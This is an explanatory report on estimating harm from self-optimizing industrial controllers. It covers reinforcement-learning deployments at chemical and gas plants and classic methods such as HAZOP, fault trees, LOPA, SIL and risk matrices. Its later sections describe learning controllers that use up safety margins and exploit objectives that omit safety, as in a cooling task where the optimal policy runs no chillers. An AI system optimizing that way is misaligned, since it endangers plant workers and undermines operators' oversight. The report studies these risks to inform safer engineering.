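# Estimating the likelihood and size of harm from autonomous industrial systems that optimize themselves

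## What are self-optimizing engineering systems, and what does "risk" mean for them?

A self-optimizing system is an engineering system that changes its own settings, rules or model during operation to improve a measured objective, such as a chemical plant's steam use per tonne of product. Engineers build such systems for process plants, power grids, robot cells and vehicle fleets. These systems grew out of ordinary automatic control, which is about a century old. Most methods for estimating the risk of industrial equipment come from a time when controllers behaved the same way throughout their use. The usefulness of those methods for self-optimizing systems depends on what the systems change and how often.

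### The control loop

Every automatic controller runs a loop in which a sensor measures something, the controller computes a response, a valve or motor carries it out, and the sensor measures again. The most widely used industrial controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which Nicolas Minorsky first proposed in 1922. It compares a quantity such as a liquid level with a target value, the setpoint, and computes the valve movement from the present gap, the accumulated past gap and the speed at which the gap is changing. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), software that uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that PID control works poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and that APC works poorly when there is rapid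 vaporization, a large change in raw material or a change to the machinery. Operators often take over by hand in these situations.

A self-optimizing system adds an updating step, in which it compares the result of its action with its objective and changes how it will respond next time. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) separates a managed subsystem, which does the useful work, from a managing subsystem, which monitors that work and adjusts it. The managing subsystem commonly follows a cycle that IBM introduced in 2005, with four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. In a plant, a fast loop moves the valves while a slower loop around it changes the rule for moving them.

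### Four kinds of system

The simplest self-optimizing system is a controller that tunes its settings within fixed rules. For example, a PID controller may react more strongly as a heat exchanger clogs with dirt, but its control rule stays the same, and an engineer can specify the full range of its allowed settings in advance.

Engineers train a frozen model by machine learning, and it no longer changes once it is in use. It moves valves differently as conditions change, but the rule that links conditions to movements stays the same. Strictly speaking, then, it optimizes the plant but not itself. We include frozen models here because their owners replace them from time to time, and because a learned rule is much harder to read than a PID formula.

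If a model keeps learning while in use, the rule that maps its inputs to outputs changes. The same pressure and temperature may produce one valve position in March and another in June, and nobody can inspect the June rule in March because it does not exist yet.

A software agent plans a series of steps towards a goal and issues the actions, often using a large language model (a model trained on text). The model may well stay fixed during use, but the agent makes a new plan each time. Emerson (2026), an American automation company, announced agents for its AspenTech AVA platform on 1 December. They carry out user-directed tasks in process-simulation and refinery-planning software, which is well removed from controlling physical equipment such as valves.

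Estimating a system's risk requires knowing both how much control it has over the plant and how it changes, since one doesn't determine the other. Yokogawa's 2022 account distinguishes AI that sets valves directly, AI that enters setpoints for conventional controllers, and AI that suggests setpoints to a human operator. A frozen model may set a valve directly, while a model that learns every night may only advise an operator.

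Sales language tends to blur the difference between frozen models and systems that keep learning in use. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written for refiners by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes a Yokogawa controller based on reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, scores the results against an objective and shifts towards the actions that score well. The paper compares the controller to an engineer who is "constantly learning". But its diagram of the controller's life cycle shows a frozen model, with two years of plant data feeding a simulator, training following from the simulator, and the finished model then going to the site. None of the deployments described below clearly involves a system that keeps learning in use.

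### What plants have installed

The longest record comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the business when the project began, and ENEOS Materials does now. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, which had not been possible with PID or APC. Yokogawa trained a controller for this task on a plant simulator, using FKDPP, an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

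The controller moved slowly from simulator to plant. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, operators spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It has been in routine service for more than four years, and ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. Rule-based limits constrain its outputs, the plant's alarms and interlocks (fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down under set conditions) remain active, and operators can switch it off.

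People did change the controller over that time. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a more stable version that went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and in it plant staff talk about building another, with the current model as a fallback. Yokogawa (2023) also reported that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Engineers therefore carry out the updating step at Yokkaichi, and they can examine each version before it controls any valves. Even so, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

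A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated controllers now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. (The company calls them "agents", which in reinforcement learning means any trained decision-makers and does not imply that they are the planning software described above.) An acid gas removal unit uses a solvent, here an amine, to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas. It then heats the solvent with steam to drive those gases off so the solvent can be reused. The unit is hard to control because the feed gas and the weather vary.

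Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant and used it to train the controllers and evaluate their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. It also connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the safety functions already in place would still apply; Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, describes the interlocks as "fully intact". The claimed savings are 10 to 15% in amine and steam and around 5% in electric power, along with a significant drop in manual intervention by operators. These are the companies' own initial figures, published while their detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives no baseline or measurement period. Yokogawa also doesn't state whether the controllers keep learning now that they are live, which is a more serious gap for a risk estimate. The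 savings figures measure efficiency and don't show how often pressure came near a limit.

Such controllers are also becoming standard commercial products. In November 2026, Yokogawa announced a new release of its CENTUM plant control system with "AI Control and AI Estimation".

Across industry, though, few operators let AI act on its own. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, 37% of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimization or process control (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). Among the deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%, so the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to about half. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, attributes the uncertainty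 to divided responsibility. One firm supplies the AI, another hosts it in the cloud, a third makes the control equipment, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

Many products on sale only advise operators. In pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes early and left the response to the operators (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026).

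Caution is even more evident with industrial data networks, the cables and switches that connect the controllers. Timo Lindfors of the IT firm Advania told the Finnish trade outlet ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. He wants any such system to present a rollback plan before it acts. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports on a survey sponsored by two security vendors. In that survey, 5.0% of respondents had AI agents in production use for industrial cybersecurity, and only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. This evidence concerns networks and security tools, so it does not apply directly to process control. The greater caution may be because a misconfigured network often has no equivalent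 of the fixed safety equipment that can catch the controller's mistakes at Yokkaichi and Fadhili.

### An invented plant

When Yokogawa asked the Yokkaichi staff how much confidence they had in their controller, one answer was that its reliability was 100%. That answer expresses trust, whereas an estimate of risk has to name a harm and give its likelihood. This is easier with a specific plant in mind, so the example here is an invented one loosely modelled on a unit like Fadhili's.

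Solvent that has absorbed hydrogen sulphide trickles down a tall vessel, called the column, while heat from steam drives the gas back out. A learning controller sets the flows of steam and solvent. Its objective is to use as little steam as possible while keeping the treated gas within specification, and it keeps updating its model from the plant's measurements as the column runs. A separate pressure trip, with its own sensor and logic, closes a shut-off valve in the steam line when the pressure reaches a fixed limit. If the pressure rises further, a relief valve opens and sends gas to a flare, which burns it. The relief valve is a spring and a disc, with no software. The controller cannot alter the trip or the relief valve.

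A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here it is toxic, flammable gas under pressure, which is present even when nothing goes wrong. Severity is how bad the harm would be. The same hazard can lead to harm of different severity, from a small leak that sends one worker to a clinic to a gas cloud that reaches the control room. A demand is a situation that requires a safety function, which is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. If the controller admits too much steam and the pressure rises to the trip's limit, that is a demand on the trip, whether or not the trip works.

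A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence independently of the others. The trip qualifies because it shares no sensor, logic or valve with the controller. A pressure ceiling written into the controller's software would not qualify, since one fault could disable both the control and the ceiling. Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the control system that reject values outside equipment limits and cap the speed of any change. These checks should reduce the number of demands, but whether they count as a protection layer depends on how separate they are. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier" at Yokkaichi.

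### Two meanings of risk

International standards define risk in two ways. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which governs the wording of safety standards, defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Peter Liggesmeyer, Rasmus Adler and Richard Hawkins give both definitions in the abstract of *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a session they organized at DATE, a European conference on electronic design.

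In a self-optimizing system, the risk to an objective can fall while the probability of harm rises. Suppose the hypothetical controller raises the column's pressure slightly to save steam. The plant now meets its energy target more dependably, so the risk to that objective has fallen. But the pressure is also closer to the trip's limit, so ordinary disturbances more often require the trip to act, and the probability of harm has risen. A careful user of ISO 31000 would list safety among the objectives and notice the conflict, but the controller's objective includes only what its designers chose to measure.

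Plant safety engineering works mainly with probability and severity, and "risk" refers to these two things from here on. Liggesmeyer, Adler and Hawkins also ask whether software could estimate and control risk on its own during operation. They point out that the software would then need an answer to the moral question of how safe is safe enough, which people have so far settled at the design stage.

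### Chance and ignorance

A probability can express two things. One is chance variation, which textbooks call aleatory uncertainty and which remains even when everyone knows the odds. For example, engineers may know from long records what share of relief valves stick when tested, but they can't predict from those records whether a particular valve will stick tomorrow.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more knowledge could in principle reduce it. For example, engineers may not know how the invented controller would respond to feed gas with twice as much hydrogen sulphide as anything in its past data. Each version of the software has a definite response, which engineers could look for by feeding that version simulated measurements. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent". Uncertainty about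 that extent is epistemic, and a month of smooth running in familiar conditions does little to reduce it.

Writers on self-adaptive software do not always distinguish the two. Mahdavi Hezavehi reviewed that literature and found that its definitions of uncertainty were varied, vague and sometimes conflicting, so a method said to "handle uncertainty" may address either one.

Some of the hardest things to predict involve several systems at once, because their interaction can produce emergent behaviour, which none of them shows alone. For instance, if two columns with separate learning controllers drew steam from one boiler, each might keep correcting for steam the other had just taken, and both could keep oscillating even though either would settle on its own.

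## How do engineers normally estimate the size and likelihood of a risk?

For a single unit such as the invented gas column, engineers can use decades-old methods to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick introduced these questions as a definition of risk in 1981. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), a national edition of the international guide IEC 31010, sorts the methods by purpose. Hazard and operability studies and failure mode and effects analysis identify risks, layer-of-protection analysis examines safeguards, and fault trees and event trees analyze likelihood and consequences. The guide lists the risk matrix among the techniques for recording and reporting.

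### Finding what can go wrong

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team that knows the process holds a series of meetings to go through the plant drawings one section at a time. The team combines each physical quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to identify possible deviations. For "more pressure", the team asks what could raise the pressure in a column, what would happen then, and which safeguards would respond. For "reverse flow", it asks whether solvent could run backwards through a pump. The team records each deviation with its causes, consequences and safeguards.

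The result is a list of scenarios without frequencies. The list depends on what the team can imagine and on a settled description of how the plant should run, because a deviation is a departure from an intended state. The method can also be used beyond pipes and vessels. *An approach for the assessment of safety risks* (Tiusanen, 2014) applies it to automated ore transport in mines.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. Analysts list the ways each one can fail (its failure modes) and how each failure would affect the system. For example, a pressure sensor could read too high and shut the column down needlessly, or read too low and hide a dangerous pressure. FMEA works well for hardware with familiar failure modes, but it usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. It is also hard to apply to a learning controller, which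 can compute a harmful setting even when every part of it works as built.

Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. For example, if the sensor that reads too low scores 10 for severity and 2 for both frequency and detection, its risk priority number is 40. A dripping sample tap that scores 4 on all three gets 64, so the team would fix it first, even though the sensor fault could kill someone.

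Krisper also asks why a hazard should count as less severe because people can detect it. Detection matters if it gives operators time to act. But multiplying the scores lets easy detection offset a possible death, and no measurement supports the size of that offset.

### Combining failures

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, called the top event. Engineers ask what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach basic events for which they have data. If they know how the system fits together and how probable each basic event is, they can calculate the probability of the top event and identify the combinations of failures that produce it.

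Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent events A and B, the rules are:

- AND: P = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which is close to P(A) + P(B) when both are small

The column's pressure trip fails if its sensor, its logic or its shut-off valve fails, so the three belong under an OR gate. If their probabilities of failure are 0.003, 0.001 and 0.006, the trip fails with a probability of about 0.01. Adding a second sensor, so that both would have to fail, puts an AND gate under the OR gate and cuts the probability of sensor failure from 0.003 to 0.000009. The trip's probability of failure falls only from about 0.01 to about 0.007, because the valve accounts for most of the failures. This kind of comparison is often more useful to a designer than the final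 number.

Engineers calculate the probabilities for the parts from failure rates and test intervals. A fault in a trip can stay hidden until someone tests the trip or the plant needs it. If hidden faults arise 0.02 times a year and technicians test the trip once a year, a fault will on average have been present for half a year when they find it. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore about 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD.

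An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and splits at each safeguard into success and failure. Suppose the column's controller causes an overpressure 0.1 times a year. The trip and the relief valve each fail with probability 0.01, and if both fail there is a 0.1 chance that someone is present and dies. The tree then has four outcomes.

| After the overpressure | Calculation | Times a year |
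|---|---|---|
| The trip shuts off the steam | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| The trip fails and the relief valve opens | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail and nobody dies | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Both fail and one person dies | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

As a check, the four frequencies add up to the initial 0.1 overpressures a year. Analysts also need to check the units. They can multiply one yearly frequency by any number of probabilities, but multiplying two frequencies would give a meaningless result in "per year squared".

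### Counting the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) follows only the path that ends in harm, usually with each number rounded to a power of ten. Analysts enter the frequency of the initiating event, the PFD of each independent layer and the chance that someone is exposed. For the column, the result is the last row of the event tree:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ deaths a year

That is one expected death per million years of operation, or one a year across a million identical columns. This figure covers only this sequence of events, and a full estimate would add the other ways the column could kill someone, such as a fire outside it or a corroded pipe.

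Engineers can also use LOPA to work out how reliable a new safeguard must be. Suppose the column had no trip and its owner would tolerate at most 10⁻⁶ deaths a year from this sequence. The estimate without a trip is 10⁻⁴ deaths a year, so the trip would have to reduce the risk by a factor of at least 100, which requires a PFD of 0.01 or lower.

A sample worksheet from ABB, a maker of control systems, applies the method to a distillation column that could rupture and catch fire. One row starts with a loss of cooling water 0.1 times a year and ends, after six safeguards, at 10⁻⁹ fires a year. Another starts with a failure of the steam control loop and ends at 10⁻⁸, because it has one fewer factor of 0.1. The missing factor fits a basic rule of LOPA that a control loop can't count as protection against an accident that its own failure starts. Nobody can check a rate of one fire in a billion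 years against experience, so its reliability depends on whether the six safeguards really fail independently of one another.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers express the required reliability of a safety function as a safety integrity level (SIL). The levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that use electrical or programmable equipment. The low-demand scale applies to functions that plants need no more than once a year, and the hourly scale applies to those they need more often or all the time. The table combines the low-demand bands from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) with the hourly bands from the guides of sensor makers such as Pepperl+Fuchs.

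| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The column's trip has 0.1 demands a year, so the low-demand scale applies. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is exactly 0.01, which puts it in SIL 1 because each PFD band includes its lower limit. Any lower PFD would reach SIL 2.

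For a low-demand function, the frequency of the hazardous event is the demand frequency multiplied by the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A continuous function has no separate demands, so its failure rate is the rate of hazardous events. For example, if a system that keeps a robot arm below a safe speed fails, the arm may immediately move dangerously fast. A rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour amounts to almost 0.09 failures a year, because a year has 8,760 hours.

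These numbers mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a valve that seizes. A software bug or a mistake in the specification is a systematic fault, which causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university teaching text, notes that engineers can't always include systematic faults in a reliability calculation. IEC 61508 therefore bases a SIL on both the calculation and evidence that people met its requirements for designing, programming and checking the safety function, which are stricter at higher levels.

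### Five assumptions beneath the number

The column's estimate of 10⁻⁶ deaths a year depends on five assumptions.

1. **The failure modes are known.** The calculation includes only the sequences that somebody thought of. A missing sequence counts as having a frequency of zero.
2. **The rates are stable.** The figure of 0.1 overpressures a year describes the future only if the column goes on meeting similar conditions and the controller goes on responding to them in a similar way.
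3. **The layers are independent.** Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if a failed trip makes a failed relief valve no more likely. Solid deposits from the solvent might block both the trip's sensor and the inlet of the relief valve, which would be a common-cause failure. If deposits did this on just one demand in a thousand, the chance of losing both layers would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the estimate would be eleven times too low.
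4. **The design is fixed.** The plant in operation has to be the plant that the engineers analysed. This worry is an old one. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted them, partly because people could modify software more easily than wiring.
5. **The whole is the sum of its parts.** Analysts divide a plant into components and sequences, estimate each one and combine the results. Two columns that upset each other through a shared boiler, with every component working to specification, would not show up in either column's fault tree.

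Ordinary plants also violate these assumptions to some extent, so engineers repeat the analysis after a modification, test their valves and add allowances for failures with a common cause. These remedies work best when changes are few and recorded. Johnson (2018), in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, sees a deeper problem with artificial intelligence in control systems, because such a system responds to new situations based on old training data, which makes both the probability and the consequences of a failure hard to work out.

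### From one column to a whole plant

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) extends fault trees and event trees to all the important accident sequences in an installation. Early attempts at it mostly failed, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford nuclear site proposed to break a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions, estimate the likelihood of each one and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's subjects.

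The multiplication can give a probability that is far too low. In a later attempt, in the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, rejected the estimates as far too optimistic and traced much of the error to common-cause failures.

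Fault trees, which engineers had used in the Minuteman missile programme, were a better way to organize the problem. In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study with Saul Levine, who worked for the commission. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, even Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who discussed the plan with Rasmussen, wondered whether they dared to attempt it. More than 50 people worked on the study for three years. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full PRA of a nuclear plant.

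The study changed the engineers' view of which accidents mattered. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large coolant pipe, but the study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk. It also found that serious accidents were more likely, but mostly less harmful, than experts had thought.

In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis endorsed the study's methods and praised its fault trees. The panel also found that the study had understated its uncertainties and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and that its executive summary claimed too much. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk values.

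Two months later, a small loss of coolant led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after operators misread their instruments and shut down pumps that the reactor needed. The study had identified this type of accident as important, but it had analysed a different reactor design and had not identified the sequence involving these operator errors. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, said some forty years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequence. Whether Three Mile Island supports that judgement depends on whether accidents of the same broad type count as one sequence even when the operators' actions differ.

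The accident helped revive PRA, and in 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using it more widely in regulation, alongside its older design rules. The study's record supports using PRA to find weak points and compare accident types, but gives much less support for treating a total such as 10⁻⁶ as a measurement.

### Ranking instead of calculating

A full PRA is expensive, so engineers make many decisions with a risk matrix instead. A team assigns each scenario a likelihood category and a severity category, then reads off a colour or score from the cell where the two meet. Red usually requires action, and green usually means the risk is acceptable. The method needs no precise data, but it relies on everything within a category being similar enough to treat alike.

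Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox in which a risk matrix misranks two risks. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, MIL-STD-882C, both are frequent enough for the top likelihood category. The first leak is rated a medium risk because each spill has negligible severity, while the second is rated a high risk. But the first leak spills 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, over five times as much fuel as the second. This comparison assumes that harm grows in proportion to the weight of fuel. If the main concern were a fire, ten pounds at once could well be worse.

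According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 petroleum-engineering papers that promoted risk matrices and found that small changes to the category limits could reorder the risks. The order could also depend on whether a high score meant a high risk or a low one, and five of the 30 papers used the less common convention. In one typical scheme, the top category began at losses of $20 million, so it put a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion one. The researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

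Defenders of risk matrices argue more modestly that people often need to know only what to look at first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for a quick view of the most significant issues, so that managers can focus on those. *The Matrix Reloaded*, a guide from the consultancy Risktec, sensibly advises teams to use a more detailed method if a decision depends on exactly which cell a risk falls in. Evidence is mixed on whether matrices make risks easy to understand, as they are reputed to do. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomized online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text.

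For the hypothetical column, a risk matrix could reasonably rank a fatal gas release above a dripping tap. But it would be a poor way to monitor a controller that changes, because the frequency of overpressures could double without moving the scenario to another cell.

### What the methods leave out in automated factories

In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on risk assessment for production systems in which networked software controls physical machines. They describe FMEA as still the most common qualitative method. In a brief search of one engineering database, they found about 1,000 papers with FMEA in the title and about 300 with HAZOP. But publication counts are an imperfect guide to practice. Another review they cite, on robots working beside people, found that practitioners were familiar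 mainly with HAZOP.

They then rated 15 methods against 13 features of modern production systems. HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and event trees received the lowest rating for AI components, for autonomy and for systems that people can reconfigure. Fault trees and FMEA did well on systems that mix mechanical, electronic and software parts. Fault injection received the top rating for AI components. In this method, engineers deliberately introduce faults into a working model or the real system and observe what happens. It can uncover realistic failures but can't show that none remain. The ratings combine the papers' recommendations with the reviewers' background knowledge, so they are informed opinions, not trial results.

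The reviewers also found gaps in how engineers apply the methods. Risk assessments commonly treat safety-critical software as fault-free once its developers have followed strict rules for design and testing. Failure data are averages for generic components, and often give one rate for all of a sensor's failures without separating frozen readings from delayed ones. For the column's trip, that difference could determine whether the failure is dangerous. More detailed models describe a changing system better, but they need more of the data that engineers lack, so their inputs can be worse.

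The review covers plants like the column less thoroughly. To concentrate on factory automation, it excluded papers whose abstracts mentioned words such as "gas", "power" or "optimization", and LOPA is not among the 15 methods it rated. But one of its findings applies to any plant with changing software. Engineers traditionally assess the risk once, before operation begins, and Morozov and colleagues want them to repeat the assessment before every software update. That is feasible at a plant like Yokkaichi, where engineers build and release each version of the controller, but much harder when the controller updates itself every night.

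## How does self-optimization change those estimates?

The estimate of 10⁻⁶ deaths a year for the invented gas column assumes 0.1 overpressures a year and a pressure trip that fails on one demand in a hundred. A learning controller can make both figures much worse even when every part of the plant works as designed. Overpressures become more frequent if the controller runs the column closer to its limits, if its objective omits something people care about, or if it meets conditions its training did not cover. The trip becomes less reliable if it shares a sensor with the controller. Other safeguards can lose their effect if the controller adapts to them.

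### Running closer to the limit

Suppliers have long sold better control as a way to run equipment closer to its limits. Control Global gives the example of a furnace that heats the feed for a reactor. A hotter feed improves the reaction, but the furnace tubes have a maximum temperature, so the setpoint has to stay safely below it. The less the temperature varies, the closer the setpoint can be to that maximum. ABB uses the same argument to promote model predictive control, a type of APC.

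Operators often keep a larger margin than the process variation requires. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* treats this as a neglected opportunity and attributes the extra margin to past incidents or a lack of process knowledge. But a margin added after an incident may be the only remaining evidence of a hazard that no sensor measures, and an optimizer cannot distinguish that margin from waste using its data.

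Some invented figures for the column show how the trade works. Suppose a high-pressure alarm sounds at 200 kilopascals (kPa), some way below the trip's limit. The pressure follows a normal distribution around its setpoint, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10 kPa. Operators keep the setpoint at 170 kPa, three standard deviations below the alarm, so the pressure exceeds the alarm limit 0.135% of the time, or about 12 hours a year. The learning controller then halves the standard deviation to 5 kPa and raises the setpoint to 185 kPa, again three standard deviations below the alarm.

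Later the pressure again varies as much as it used to, perhaps because the feed gas has become less steady, but the setpoint doesn't change. The 15 kPa margin is now only 1.5 standard deviations, so the pressure is above the alarm limit 6.7% of the time, or about 24 days a year, roughly fifty times as much as before.

| Setpoint (kPa) | Standard deviation (kPa) | Margin in standard deviations | Time above the alarm limit |
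|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 10 | 3 | 0.135% |
| 170 | 5 | 6 | 0.0000001% |
| 185 | 5 | 3 | 0.135% |
| 185 | 7.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 185 | 10 | 1.5 | 6.7% |

Halving the variation without moving the setpoint would have made the column far safer, although a normal curve is too unreliable at six standard deviations to show by how much. Instead, the controller moved the setpoint closer to the limit and used the whole improvement to save steam. The alarm record doesn't show this, because the column spends the same share of time above the limit as before. But the column now depends on the controller continuing to perform well.

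These percentages are shares of time, but a risk estimate requires the number of events. If the pressure fluctuates at the same pace as before, the standard formula for a normally distributed signal gives about 29 times as many crossings of the alarm limit. The rest of the fiftyfold increase in time past the limit comes from longer excursions.

A controller that keeps measuring the variation would lower the setpoint again, but only after a delay. Suppose it calculates the standard deviation from the last 30 days of data. Three days after the old variation returns, the calculated value has risen only from 5 to 5.7 kPa. The controller has lowered the setpoint by about 2 kPa, and the pressure is still above the alarm limit about 4% of the time.

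Advanced controllers that don't learn have often lost their early performance. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older Oil & Gas Journal article, reports that they commonly fall to half their original value within three years. It also cites a Shell survey in which such controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which they ran 77% of the time. These figures measure lost profit and switched-off software, and they don't show that accidents followed. Operators who switch a controller off can also lower the setpoint by hand, but a slow decline is more worrying because it may give them no obvious moment to do so.

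### What the objective leaves out

*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes practice tasks for controllers of large cooling plants. In the simplest task, the controller chooses how many chillers to run, with no requirement on temperature. Chillers use more power than anything else in the plant, so the optimal policy is to run none. In another, the controller sets the chiller temperature, and the optimal policy is to choose the highest one available. The researchers made these tasks easy on purpose, but if designers forgot to include a temperature requirement, their controller would arrive at the same policy and get the same perfect score.

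Designers of real systems add constraints to prevent this. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane that cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two sites, and lists keeping within constraints among the main challenges. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use from those that pass its safety check. If none pass, it returns control to the building's existing control sequence. This protects against the dangers the designers listed, as long as the controller's predictions are right.

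Putting a price on danger is a weaker remedy than setting a constraint. Suppose each trip of the gas column costs €2,000 in lost production, and running at the higher pressure saves €40,000 of steam a year. If the objective counts only these two sums, the higher pressure saves money overall until it causes 20 extra trips a year, 200 times the original rate of 0.1. The designers could add a charge for possible deaths, but each overpressure leads to a death with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so even at €10 million per death the charge is only €100 per trip. That lowers the break-even point from 20 extra trips a year to about 19. An owner who wants to stay below a fixed level of risk has to impose that level as a limit.

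### Conditions outside the training

Test results for a controller apply to the conditions of the tests. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that researchers at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained to defend industrial networks against intruders. They built a replica network with three supervisory computers, two programmable controllers and two water tanks, then attacked it repeatedly over 14 days and recorded the traffic in 40,000 half-minute periods. The agent learned to infer from six traffic counts how far an intruder had got, and to either do nothing or reset parts of the network. The best version performed nearly as well as an agent with a complete view of the network.

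That result covers one network and one type of attacker. Modelling how traffic varies with the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million measurements, 2,500 times as many as the researchers had, so they modelled only how it varies with the attacker's actions. The best agent also relied on a built-in description of how the attacker behaves. It may also do well on network layouts and types of attack that the researchers did not study, but its score on the replica gives no basis for estimating how often it would fail there.

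An optimizer can also take a plant into unfamiliar conditions by itself. In the gas column's old operating record, the pressure was above 185 kPa 6.7% of the time, mostly briefly. With the setpoint at 185 kPa, the pressure is above that level half the time, so the controller now relies heavily on a range that had few readings in its earlier data. Some controllers also explore, occasionally trying an action because its result is uncertain. The controller in the cooling trials did this among the actions that had passed its safety check.

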